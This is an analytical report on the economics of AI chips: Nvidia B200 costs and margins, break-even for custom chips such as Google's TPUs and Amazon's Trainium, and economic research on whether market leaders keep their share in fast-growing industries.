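The dies, which do all the arithmetic, are among the cheaper parts. Epoch AI assumes TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and about 60% of the dies on it work. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of this size, so each good one costs about $440. Packaging failures add slightly more to the total cost than the dies do, because each failure also destroys the expensive memory. Epoch thinks between 65% and 95% of packages work, so this loss could be from $420 to $1,700.

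Epoch AI uses an average selling price of $37,000. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, then said prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell the chip alone. At $37,000, the gross margin on the chip is about 83%. Nvidia's overall margin is lower, probably because it sells most B200s in servers and racks whose other parts carry smaller markups. The $6,400 production cost excludes research, software and networking.

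Epoch's estimate uses an HBM price of $14 to $17 a gigabyte, from before the steep rises of 2026. If that price doubled, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and the margin at a selling price of $37,000 would fall to about 73%.

### What a custom chip costs

The table shows Epoch's January 2026 price estimates, converted to a price per H100-equivalent. Google's figure is what it pays its design partner Broadcom, and Amazon's is roughly what the chip costs Amazon.

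| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $11,700 | 2.3 | $5,000 |

Google pays about a third of what Nvidia charges for the same peak speed, even with Broadcom's margin included. Google's Ironwood chip has as much HBM as a B200. If it also costs about as much to make, Broadcom keeps roughly $5,300 of the $11,700 Google pays, or 45%, for its engineering and profit. This is a rough guess, but a share that large would explain why Google brought in MediaTek as a second partner.

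The price per chip leaves out the cost of development, which Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN puts at several hundred million dollars for one design. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, also assumes that a first custom chip uses 45% to 55% of its peak memory speed, compared with 60% for Nvidia's. The buyer would then need more chips for the same work, and also needs software engineers for as long as the chips are in use.

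### How many chips a buyer needs

A custom chip pays for itself once the savings cover the fixed costs. The break-even number is

N = F/(P − c)

where F is the fixed cost, P is the price of one unit of Nvidia capacity, and c is the cost of matching that unit with custom chips. Take one B200 as the unit and suppose the following:

- F is $1 billion. This pays for $550 million of development and 300 software engineers at $500,000 a year for three years.
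- P is $52,000, made up of $37,000 for the GPU and $15,000 for its share of the server, network and building.
- c is $28,000, made up of $13,000 for a custom chip as fast as the B200 and the same $15,000 for everything else.

The GPU's price comes from Epoch, and the $13,000 is Ironwood's price scaled up to match the B200's speed. The other numbers are assumptions. The buyer saves $24,000 on each GPU it replaces, so it breaks even after replacing about 42,000.

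If the custom chip is 30% slower, the buyer needs 1.43 custom chips (1/0.7) to replace each GPU, and 1.43 times as much of everything else. The cost c rises to $40,000 and the saving halves. The table also shows what happens if Nvidia cuts the GPU's price by 20%.

| Case | P | c | GPUs replaced at break-even | Custom chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | $52,000 | $28,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
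| 30% slower | $52,000 | $40,000 | 83,000 | 119,000 |
| Same speed, Nvidia cuts its price by 20% | $44,600 | $28,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 30% slower, Nvidia cuts its price by 20% | $44,600 | $40,000 | 217,000 | 311,000 |

At Nvidia's current price, a chip 46% slower than the B200 would save nothing at all, however many the buyer made.

Arriving late has a similar effect to being slow. Nvidia's price per H100-equivalent fell by roughly a quarter a year, from $25,000 for the H100 to $14,600 for the B200, which came out about two years later. A custom chip that is a year late therefore has to beat a price about a quarter lower. The buyer must also pay most of the fixed cost again for each new generation.

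These volumes are small for the biggest buyers. Epoch estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 Google received TPUs with as much computing power as about 315,000 B200s. At that rate, it would pass the first break-even point in less than two weeks. The saving per chip therefore matters far more to Google than a billion dollars of fixed cost. A company that needs only 20,000 GPUs would never recover that cost.

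### Matsuoka's limit of 25% to 30%

Matsuoka estimates how much a newcomer could save by designing its own chip and building a data centre for it. At a volume of 100,000 units, a chip in the class of Nvidia's Rubin would cost $42,000 to $50,000, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 for one from a merchant supplier. Matsuoka then adds the cost of power, operations and the rest of the system, and calculates the cost of reading a petabyte (a million gigabytes) from memory, because memory speed usually limits text generation. This costs about 7.2 cents with a well-executed custom chip, about 8.2 cents with an average one, and at least 10.5 cents with one that is late or has poor software. A merchant chip costs roughly the same as the average custom chip on this measure. Matsuoka concludes that a custom chip's advantage over new merchant chips can't be much more than 25% to 30%.

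The chip cost in this estimate looks too high. If Nvidia sold Rubin for $58,000 to $78,000 with a gross margin of 75%, each chip would cost only about $15,000 to $20,000 to make. Matsuoka attributes 45% to 50% of the estimated cost to memory. For a chip with as much memory as Rubin, that implies a memory price of roughly $60 to $80 a gigabyte, four or five times what Epoch assumed for the B200. A small buyer in a shortage would pay more for memory than Nvidia does, but probably not that much more.

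The limit itself holds up better. Suppose the custom chip costs $20,000 and the rest of the system costs $29,000, as Matsuoka assumes for a $58,000 GPU. Matsuoka's formula then gives a saving of 25% to 31% if the custom chip uses 50% to 55% of its peak memory speed. The chip costs only about a third as much as the GPU, but the server, building, power and staff cost the same either way, and lower utilisation reduces the saving further. A designer who matched Nvidia's 60% utilisation would save 37%. The limit therefore seems reasonable for a first chip but too low for a company with Google's experience.

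Matsuoka also gives a newcomer a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. These odds are personal judgement, as Matsuoka acknowledges, and so are the weights on the five market scenarios behind them. The prices and utilisation rates are assumptions too. Matsuoka raises the chance of success to between 45% and 50% for a newcomer with guaranteed demand, a long-term memory contract and delivery in 2027. Large technology companies usually have at least the guaranteed demand. Because the paper assesses Anthropic's prospects, Matsuoka warns readers that Anthropic's Claude helped develop the paper's models and drafts.

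Custom chips also have to compete with old GPUs. An H100 whose owner has already written off its purchase price costs about 5.4 cents per petabyte to run, less than Matsuoka's best new custom chip. Owners who have enough power have little reason to replace such GPUs, so rivals have to win share mainly from new purchases.

### Independent tests of cost and speed

Tests of whole systems serving users show how much of the saving from a cheaper chip remains. The sections on Google and Amazon detail the tests behind the TPU and Trainium results in the table. All three tests are from SemiAnalysis, so an error in its cost model could affect all of them.

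| Rival chip | Nvidia chips | Model and setup | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, 200 tokens a second per user | July 2026 cost model | AMD's chip could not reach this speed |
| Google Ironwood | B200 | An open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit form | 2026 | Up to 50% more output per dollar |
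| Amazon Trainium3 | GB300 | Replayed coding sessions (AgentX) | November 2026 | Up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar |

Nvidia's products differed widely in cost in the DeepSeek test. At 200 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $1.41 on a B300 server, about $2.15 on a B200 server, $2.10 in a GB300 rack and $5.92 in a GB200 rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. All four used 4-bit numbers. The racks would probably do better at slower response speeds, where they can serve many more people at once. On the AgentX coding sessions, which have much longer inputs, none of the Nvidia or AMD systems with results for this model could reach 200 tokens a second.

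Ironwood's result is modest, given that Google buys the chip for a third of what Nvidia charges for the same speed. The cost of the rest of the system probably explains part of the difference, and Google's margin on outside sales another part, so Google saves more than its customers do.

The cost of a chip's output can depend more on how busy the chip is than on which chip it is. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests arrived and how fully they used the hardware. A buyer that switches to a chip with 50% more output per dollar, but keeps it half as busy as its GPUs, pays more per token.

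### How an alternative lowers Nvidia's price

A buyer can benefit from a rival chip without installing it. Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for capacity that costs it $25 to produce, and the buyer could do the same work on another chip for $80, including the cost of switching. The buyer has no reason to pay Nvidia more than $80, and Nvidia still profits at any price above $25. If they agree on $80 or less, the buyer saves at least $20 and doesn't have to change its software.

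For the largest customers, even a small discount could pay for a chip programme. Microsoft spent roughly $40 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025. A 5% discount would have saved it $2 billion, twice the fixed cost in the break-even example. Matsuoka counts bargaining power with suppliers as part of the value of a mediocre custom chip.

A customer's threat to leave is much weaker during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else for $100. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the fiscal year to January 2028, but that Nvidia could not get enough supply to grow that fast. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Hyperscalers' chips did not force prices down in the previous generation either.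 Before Blackwell shipped, SemiAnalysis estimated that the H100's gross margin was more than 85% and wrote that buyers had to take what Nvidia gave them.

Nvidia's contracts are private, so any discounts are hard to see. The company has let some large customers with good credit pay later, which helped raise its average collection time from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. At an interest rate of 5%, 15 more days to pay are worth only about 0.2% of the price.

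Frontier labs have received far more. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them, Kress said. It also guaranteed a $105 billion lease for OpenAI, which promised to use only Nvidia's equipment on the site. That promise was valuable because OpenAI also had contracts for AMD's chips and its own. Nvidia may prefer guarantees to discounts because a guarantee costs nothing unless the customer defaults, and it doesn't create a lower price that other customers can ask for.

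### Why Nvidia's gross margin is falling

If competition were already forcing Nvidia to cut prices, its gross margin should be falling. It has barely moved so far, but Nvidia expects it to drop. Both forecasts in the table date from August 2026.

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027, forecast | 71% to 72% |
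| Fiscal year to January 2028, forecast | 72% to 73% |

The October figure in NVIDIA's results was better than the 74% the company had forecast. Blackwood points out that racks combine processors, memory and networking with different cost structures, which could explain small changes like the latest one. Kress blamed the larger drop ahead on "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices were heading even higher in 2027. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* gives the same reason.

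The arithmetic supports Kress, though Nvidia would naturally rather blame memory than competitors. On $100 of sales that cost Nvidia $25, the margin falls from 75% to 71.5% if costs rise by 14%, to $28.50, or if Nvidia cuts its price by 12%, to about $88. If memory makes up 40% of Nvidia's costs, a 35% rise in memory prices would increase total costs by that 14%. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Matsuoka, though HBM contracts don't follow them exactly. Nvidia is also raising its prices rather than cutting them. Kress said the increases would take effect in the quarter beginning 1 February 2027, and Shilov also links the new pricing to rising costs.

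If Nvidia's cost stayed at $28.50, it would need to charge about $103.60 for its gross margin to recover to the forecast level of about 72.5%. That would leave a gross profit of $75.10, almost the same as before, which suggests that Nvidia is adding the extra cost to its price roughly dollar for dollar. To get back to a 75% margin, it would have to charge $114.

Competition may be one reason Nvidia doesn't charge $114. A company can usually raise its prices when demand exceeds supply, but some of Nvidia's customers can now turn to other chips. Existing contracts or a wish to keep customers' projects affordable could also explain why Nvidia doesn't charge more, and Nvidia has not mentioned rivals as a reason.

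Expensive memory also hurts Nvidia's rivals. The $2,900 of memory in a B200 is about 8% of its price, while the same amount would be about 25% of what Google pays for an Ironwood chip. If memory prices doubled and every supplier passed on only the extra cost, the B200's price would rise by about 8% and Ironwood's by about 25%. Google would still save the same number of dollars per chip, but a smaller percentage.

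### How far Nvidia could cut prices

Nvidia lowers the cost of computing mostly by releasing faster chips. Kress said that the company's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity rose from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Vera Rubin rack does about 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the first Blackwell rack, so customers pay Nvidia 60% more per gigawatt but about 70% less for the same work. Nvidia claims a much larger gain, with a cost per token 35 times lower than Blackwell Ultra's, but it chose the comparison. A custom chip that did the same work for less money than Blackwell may not be cheaper than Vera Rubin.

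Nvidia could also charge less. At its latest quarter's costs, it could cut all its prices by about 46% and still match AMD's adjusted gross margin of 54%.

But cutting prices for everyone would be very expensive. With the same sales volume, a 20% cut would have reduced the quarter's revenue by $23 billion and its operating income by 30%, from $77.5 billion to about $54 billion. Nvidia would earn more by making that cut only if it would otherwise have lost more than about 27% of its sales. For a 10% cut, the threshold is about 13%. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it has little reason to make either cut. It can instead offer better terms to the few customers most likely to leave.

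A surplus of chips would change this. If Nvidia cut the B200's price by 46%, the slower custom chip in the break-even example, which is 30% slower than the B200, would cost about $5,000 more than the Nvidia capacity it replaced. A custom chip as fast as the B200 would still save about $7,000 per chip and break even at roughly 140,000 units. Price cuts could make weak chip programmes not worth pursuing, but a chip as good and as cheap as Google's would still be worth making.

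## Whether market share lasts in fast-growing markets: theory and statistics

Cheaper chips give Nvidia's customers a reason to leave, but economists have found no rule that leaders of fast-growing markets lose their position. Growth makes past sales less important, and studies of Greek and Japanese industry found that market shares shift more where sales grow quickly. Yet many leaders stay first for decades. Nearly all the evidence comes from products that most buyers could not have made themselves.

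### Why a lead can last

Some products become more useful as more people adopt them, because adopters write software for them and find their faults. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how this can lead one of two equally good technologies to take the whole market. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, and buyers arrive in random order. Once A is 21 adopters ahead, its lead adds 2.1 to its relative value, which outweighs the 2-point preference some buyers have for B, so every later buyer chooses A.

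Only the number of adopters matters in Arthur's model, so faster growth just brings lock-in sooner. But lock-in is no longer certain if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. That may be true of CUDA, since the millionth user probably adds much less to its libraries than the thousandth did. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology, but an owner can cut its price or pay for the missing software, as AMD and Google have done.

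A leader may also have lower costs because it has had more practice. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Cabral and Riordan modelled two firms whose unit costs fall with every sale until they reach a minimum. Under fairly broad conditions, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, so its lead tends to grow. Its cost advantage ends when both firms reach the minimum.

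Growth can help the follower catch up. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20% each time it doubles its total output. A leader that has made 400 units has unit costs 36% below those of a rival that has made 100. If each makes another 800, the leader's cost advantage shrinks to about 9%. AI chip companies also share some of this learning, because TSMC manufactures chips for nearly all of them.

Switching costs can work for or against a leader. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the theory, explains that a firm with many captive customers is tempted to charge them a high price and leave newcomers to its rivals. Suppose production costs nothing, and a leader has 80 captive customers who will pay $100 each, while newcomers will pay only $80. With 10 newcomers, the leader earns $8,000 by charging $100 and $7,200 by charging $80, so it lets the newcomers go. With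 100 newcomers, it earns $14,400 by charging $80, so it competes for them. Fast growth can therefore make a leader defend its share harder. A leader that can quote each customer a different price doesn't face this choice, and Nvidia's contracts are private.

Network effects push more strongly towards a single winner, because buyers want the platform they expect others to choose. These expectations can protect a leader even from a better product, but they can change quickly if a few large buyers announce that they are switching.

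*Product Differentiation, Industry Concentration and Market Share Turbulence* (2005), a study of European Union industries from 1987 to 1997, gives a reason why growth might protect a market leader. When buyers broadly agree on what makes a product better, a larger market justifies more spending on research and advertising. The resulting advantage is harder for rivals to copy, so it lasts longer. This seems to fit AI chips well, since every buyer wants more speed for less money and power.

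### Why leaders lose share

New buyers have no old software to move, so switching costs like CUDA's don't affect them directly. CUDA can still influence their choice of chips because most of the engineers they hire already know it.

High margins also attract competitors. If a leader keeps 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit, a rival can charge less and still make money. But chips take years to develop, so the leader can enjoy high margins for a while before rivals arrive.

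Leaders sometimes hold back a new product to protect an old one. Suppose a leader earns $30 on each old chip and would earn $40 on a better one. Replacing the old chip would gain it only $10 a sale, while a newcomer with the same design would gain the full $40. The leader has a much stronger reason to launch the better chip if it expects the newcomer to launch anyway, because it would otherwise lose the $30 it earns on each old chip.

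*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) says that Gillette kept its lead in safety razors by constantly innovating, even when new razors took sales from its older brands. Gillette had entered the market late, and *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) uses it as an example of a company that overtook a pioneer through innovation. Nvidia's yearly releases suggest that it isn't holding back new chips to protect sales of its older ones.

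Market shares can also shift because some firms expand sooner than others. *Competition and Market Share Variation* (Ogur, 1978), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, reports that the economist Michael Gort expected rapid growth to unsettle shares for this reason. In AI chips this could favour Nvidia, the leader, because it has reserved more memory and packaging than anyone else.

### How growth changes an installed share

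Suppose a leader made 80 of the 100 units in use and now wins half of new sales. If the market grows by 10%, buyers add 10 units, including five of the leader's, and its share of the installed base falls to 85/110, or about 77%. If the market doubles, its share falls to 130/200, or 65%. In general, a leader with an installed share *s* that wins a share *w* of new sales will have a share of

(*s* + *wg*)/(1 + *g*)

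after the market grows by *g*, where 10% growth means *g* = 0.1. At 10% a year, the gap between the leader's installed share and its share of new sales takes about seven years to halve. In a market that doubles every year, it takes one.

In this example, the leader loses share because its portion of new sales has dropped from 80% to 50% in both cases. Growth only determines how soon the installed base reflects that drop. If the leader had kept winning 80% of new sales, its share of the installed base would have stayed at 80% at any rate of growth.

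Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run, and their owners then have to choose again which chips to buy. The table assumes that owners retire and replace a quarter of all units each year, which would fit a working life of about four years.

| Leader's installed share after one year | Market grows 10% | Market doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No units retire | 77% | 65% |
| A quarter retire, and the leader wins half of all sales | 70% | 61% |
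| A quarter retire, and 90% of replacements are from the same maker | 76% | 64% |

Short chip lives matter most when growth is slow, because replacements then make up most of the sales. At 10% growth, retirements reduce the leader's share by another seven percentage points if owners choose a supplier anew, but by only about one point if they are loyal. The difference is smaller when the market doubles, because most purchases then add chips rather than replace old ones.

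The example so far assumes that uncommitted buyers purchase all the added units, but existing customers may buy most of them. Suppose the market doubles by adding 100 units. Existing customers buy 80 of these, 80% of them from the leader, and new customers buy the other 20, half of them from the leader. The leader then ends the year with 154 of 200 units, or 77%, the same share as after 10% growth in the first case.

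The five largest US hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity and increased their share in 2024 and 2025, so most of the growth came from repeat buyers. These buyers may still switch suppliers. A hyperscaler often buys chips for a new model that needs new kernels anyway, and its order can easily be large enough to justify the cost of switching.

### Whether shares move more in growing industries

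Ogur's model shows why market growth might not change firms' shares on average. Some customers stay with their supplier out of habit, while the rest search for one. If they and any new customers choose firms in proportion to existing shares, each firm is expected to grow as fast as the market, and shares change only by chance.

Ogur then examined the four largest firms in each of nine US industries, including cars, beer and aluminium, mostly between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. Market shares were slightly steadier in faster-growing industries, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. It is also weak evidence because it rests on only nine industry growth rates, none of them close to that of AI chips.

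Caves and Porter (1978), in *Market Structure, Oligopoly, and Stability of Market Shares*, expected growth to have opposite effects in different industries. Rapid growth can upset an unspoken understanding among a few firms not to compete too hard. Where there are more firms, growth can give them less reason to fight over share, because all of them can expand. Their results were mixed, according to Papadogonas and Droucopoulos (2006), in *Market Share Mobility in Greek Manufacturing Industry*. The AI chip market is concentrated enough for the first effect, but there is no sign that Nvidia and its rivals have such an understanding.

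Papadogonas and Droucopoulos used sales records from 4,173 Greek firms making 261 products. For each product, they calculated the correlation between firms' market shares in 1989 and in 1992, where a value of 1 would mean that the pattern of shares had not changed. The correlation was lower for products whose sales had risen or fallen quickly.

Growth had a statistically clear but small effect. An extra 100 percentage points of growth over the three years lowered the correlation by about 0.07 across all industries and 0.11 in highly concentrated ones. Average correlations ranged from 0.47 in the least stable fifth of industries to 0.94 in the most stable fifth, so most of the variation must have other causes. The study left out products that only one firm made, which excludes some of the most secure leaders and may make shares look less stable than they were.

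In *Changes in Concentration, Turbulence, and the Dynamics of Market Shares* (1997), Davies and Geroski studied more than 200 leading firms in Britain over the period 1979 to 1986. They estimated how each firm's growth depended on its circumstances and on chance, and used this to draw conclusions about its industry. The largest firms' combined share was usually stable even when their individual shares changed a good deal. Papadogonas and Droucopoulos read their results as showing that both rapid growth and rapid decline make shares less stable. The sample covers only leading firms, so it is less informative about newcomers.

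Kato and Honjo (2006), in *Market Share Instability and the Dynamics of Competition*, followed Japanese manufacturing industries over several years, which allowed them to control for lasting differences between industries. They too found that growth made leading firms' shares less stable. They also found that shares were steadier in highly concentrated industries. The AI chip market is both fast-growing and highly concentrated, so the two findings suggest opposite effects on the stability of Nvidia's share.

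The evidence that growth makes market shares less stable is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more stable. But none of these studies covered an industry whose output grew 2.5-fold a year for several years, and a less stable share can rise as well as fall.

### How long leaders stay first

A company can lose share for years and still be the largest in its market. Economists have long disagreed about how long leaders usually last. The business historian Alfred Chandler emphasized lasting differences in firms' capabilities, while followers of Joseph Schumpeter expected newcomers to overtake leaders fairly quickly. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) argues that neither side had said what would count as a long time.

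Sutton compared market shares in 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries from 1974 to 1999 with a random walk, in which each year's change in share is independent of the last and neither firm has a lasting advantage. The variance of the yearly change in a firm's share, a measure of how widely the changes spread, rose in proportion to the share. The square root of the share therefore varied by about the same amount for large and small firms, which makes the comparison much simpler.

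A market leader can stay ahead for a long time even by chance. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia and Google had about 64% and 21% of the AI computing capacity sold. The square roots of these percentages are 8 and about 4.6. Suppose each square root typically moves up or down by 0.5 a year, which changes the leader's share by about 8 percentage points and the rival's by nearly 5. If the moves are random and independent, the rival has only about a 3% chance of taking the lead at some point within five years, 13% within ten and 21% within fifteen. These chances would be higher if the rival gained mainly at the leader's expense, as happened in Sutton's four most concentrated industries.

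Sutton measured volatility in each industry and predicted how many leaders their closest rivals would overtake.

| Years from the start | Leaders overtaken | Number expected by chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7 to 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1 to 16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4 to 18.9 |

Leaders lasted a little longer than chance would predict, though the numbers in the table are still within the range expected from chance. They fell outside that range for two of the four starting dates Sutton tried. Another test covered 18 industries in which the top two firms had already changed places. If neither firm had a lasting advantage, the two should have changed places again in about nine of these industries during the second half of the remaining years, but they did so in only five. No new entrant overtook the leader in any industry.

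The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders tend to last in at least some industries, but Sutton doubted that a single mechanism explained this. In cash registers, technology changed quickly and the lead changed hands repeatedly. Margarine makers constantly introduced new products, but their market shares hardly moved because rivals copied each success at once. In pocket calculators, the top two firms raised their spending on innovation and both gained share while smaller firms lost it.

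Sutton did not estimate the effect of growth. The sample includes only industries with at least 23 years of consistent records, so it misses industries that appeared, disappeared or changed beyond recognition during the period. The industries are also narrowly defined. One of the 45 was English typewriters, and a firm could have led it throughout while computers took over most of the work.

*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) found that Japanese manufacturers that led their industries in 1975 stayed first for another 20 years on average. *Empirical Studies on the Dynamics of Industries* (Kato, 2008), a dissertation that covers the same period, 1975 to 2004, found that leaders were less likely to last in growing and research-intensive industries and more likely to last in capital-intensive ones. The AI chip industry has all three traits, although most of its factories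 belong to TSMC and the memory makers rather than Nvidia.

The average of 20 years probably overstates how long a typical new leader lasts, because a study that starts with the leaders of a given year is less likely to include firms that held first place only briefly. The Japanese study also covers a period when the government let some industries form cartels, which helped their leaders keep first place.

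Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, found that firms overtook US industry leaders much less often after about 2000 than in the 1990s. They linked the change partly to large firms' investment in their own software. That explanation could apply to Nvidia, which developed CUDA, but also to Google and Amazon, which have invested at least as heavily in their own software.

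### Pioneers and early leaders

Studies from the 1970s and 1980s generally found that the first company in a market keeps a large share. Many used PIMS, a database of information that businesses report about themselves. Pioneers in the database had about 29% of their markets on average. In one PIMS sample of 1,209 industrial businesses, late entrants had 15%.

Golder and Tellis pointed out that PIMS includes only businesses that survived, and that 52% of them called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. A successful company may believe that it was first when it was only early. To find out who sold each product first, Golder and Tellis therefore went back to books and magazines, preferring those written when the product was new. The table shows their results for 36 mostly consumer products, including cameras, tyres, personal computers and video recorders. An early leader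 is the company with the largest share when a market's growth phase begins.

| Outcome by about 1990 | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still first | 11% | 53% |
| Still first, products introduced after the Second World War | 6% | 44% |

Failures accounted for about half of the difference from PIMS. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, and Golder and Tellis attribute most of the remaining gap to companies that had wrongly called themselves pioneers. Among pioneers of durable goods, 67% failed, compared with 28% for goods such as detergent, probably because technology changes faster in durables.

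Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after pioneers, though the gap was only five years in post-war markets. Golder and Tellis think these companies succeeded because they saw the opportunity and committed large resources to it. In many cases, their investment may have started the market's growth. But Golder and Tellis didn't measure how growth rates affected survival, and they counted as early leaders only companies that had already beaten their first competitors.

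Nvidia resembles the early leaders more than the pioneers. Intel was selling a chip for neural networks around 1990, long before anyone used Nvidia's GPUs for this work. But if the market is defined as programmable chips for training large neural networks, Nvidia could count as the pioneer. Golder and Tellis warn that every leader can be called a pioneer if the category is narrow enough.

The 53% figure is the most relevant, but it is a weak guide. It comes from well-established products, some chosen because they had famous pioneers or long-lived leaders. It also covers decades, while buyers of AI chips mostly care about the next few years.

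### Shakeouts and the pace of change

Many fast-growing industries attract a crowd of companies and then lose most of them. Steven Klepper's *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996) attributes this to research being worth more to larger firms. An improvement that saves $1 a unit is worth $1 million to a firm that makes a million units but $100,000 to one that makes 100,000. Large firms therefore do more research and lower their costs faster. As output grows and prices fall, new firms stop entering and small ones leave. The number of US car makers fell from more than 200 around 1909 to fewer than a dozen by 1941, even though Americans were buying far more cars.

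Kato found a similar pattern in Japanese motorcycles after the Second World War. The number of makers rose and then fell sharply within about 20 years. Leading firms' shares were volatile until the industry matured. Companies that entered early and on a large scale were more likely to survive, as were those with better products. Both histories include companies that failed, which avoids the main problem with PIMS.

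A shakeout threatens small chip start-ups far more than Google or Amazon, which have enough demand of their own to spread research costs over large volumes. Entrants with related experience can also do well. *Dominance by Birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) showed that radio manufacturers came to dominate US television manufacturing. Google and Amazon had years of experience building data centres before they designed AI chips, though building data centres is less closely related to designing chips than making radios was to making televisions.

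*The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (Suarez and Lanzolla, 2005) argues that how long an early lead lasts depends on how fast the market and the technology change.

| | Slow market growth | Fast market growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow technical change** | A lasting lead is likely | A lasting lead is likely for a company with enough resources to serve the growing market |
| **Fast technical change** | A lasting lead is unlikely at first, and the company needs money to wait for sales | A lasting lead is very unlikely |

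AI chips belong in the bottom right, which looks bad for Nvidia. But the framework is based on examples such as sewing machines and personal computers, not on a statistical sample. It also treats the pace of technical change mostly as outside a company's control. Nvidia sets much of that pace, and fast change hurts a leader most when others develop the new technology.

### When a few buyers can make the product themselves

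Most of these statistics describe markets where shares change through many separate decisions. When there are only a few buyers, shares can change much more suddenly. Suppose each buyer places its whole order with one maker and has a 70% chance of choosing the leader. The leader's share will typically differ from 70% by about 5 percentage points if there are 100 buyers of equal size, and by about 20 if there are five. Real hyperscalers split their orders, which reduces the swings, but Sutton's small yearly shocks are still a poor model of a market where one company can order several gigawatts at a time.

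Statistics based on sales also usually leave out what a company makes for its own use, so they would understate Nvidia's loss of market share if Microsoft replaced some of its Nvidia GPUs with Maia chips. Ogur listed possible causes of unstable shares that the study had left out, including custom-built products and vertical integration, in which a company makes its own supplies.

Klepper's point about research costs probably applies best to AI chips. These costs give Nvidia an advantage over small rivals, but much less protection from a buyer whose own demand is very large and certain, such as Google, which didn't have to win customers before it could make TPUs in volume. The European study's argument that larger markets lead to more research should also apply, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all releasing chips faster as the market grows.

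The findings on consumer habits are much less useful here, because an AI company that spends billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to test rival products. Pioneers of soft drinks or detergent can benefit from shoppers who stay with a brand that works and have little reason to try others. Theories of switching costs still apply to smaller AI chip customers, and therefore to the cloud companies that rent GPUs to them.

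A company that makes chips for its own use can replace only the chips it would otherwise have bought. Customers other than hyperscalers provided 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, and most of them will never design a chip. Companies with their own chips can reach those customers only by selling or renting out the chips, and then they face the same software, support and supply problems as any other rival.

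A high market share may also be weaker evidence of Nvidia's market power than it would be in most industries. Lima and Resende (2020) note that a large share may be necessary for market power but is not enough to prove it. Nvidia could keep a high share by giving better terms to buyers able to make their own chips, but it would then earn less per chip.

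## Earlier technology leaders and what happened to their market share

3dfx and Nokia each led a fast-growing market and lost nearly all of it within about five years. Intel and Cisco lost share far more slowly, and their sales kept growing for years while their share fell. Late products were the main cause at 3dfx and Intel. Nokia missed a change of platform, and some of Cisco's largest customers built their own equipment. Nvidia's position is closest to Cisco's, but Nvidia depends much more on large customers that build their own equipment.

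These four companies are well known partly because they lost share, so their record doesn't show how often leaders do. A sample of just these four would give a failure rate of 100%, while a sample of Microsoft in PC operating systems and ASML in chip-making machines would give a rate near zero. The four cases are more useful for showing how a lead can end.

### 3dfx

Former engineers from the workstation maker Silicon Graphics founded 3dfx in 1994. Its first Voodoo chips reached PC gamers in late 1996 on cards that cost about $300. PC games had no good standard way to control a 3D chip, so 3dfx wrote its own programming interface, Glide. According to The Digital Antiquarian, Glide had fewer than 100 commands, compared with more than 300 in the professional standard OpenGL, and it worked only on 3dfx's chips.

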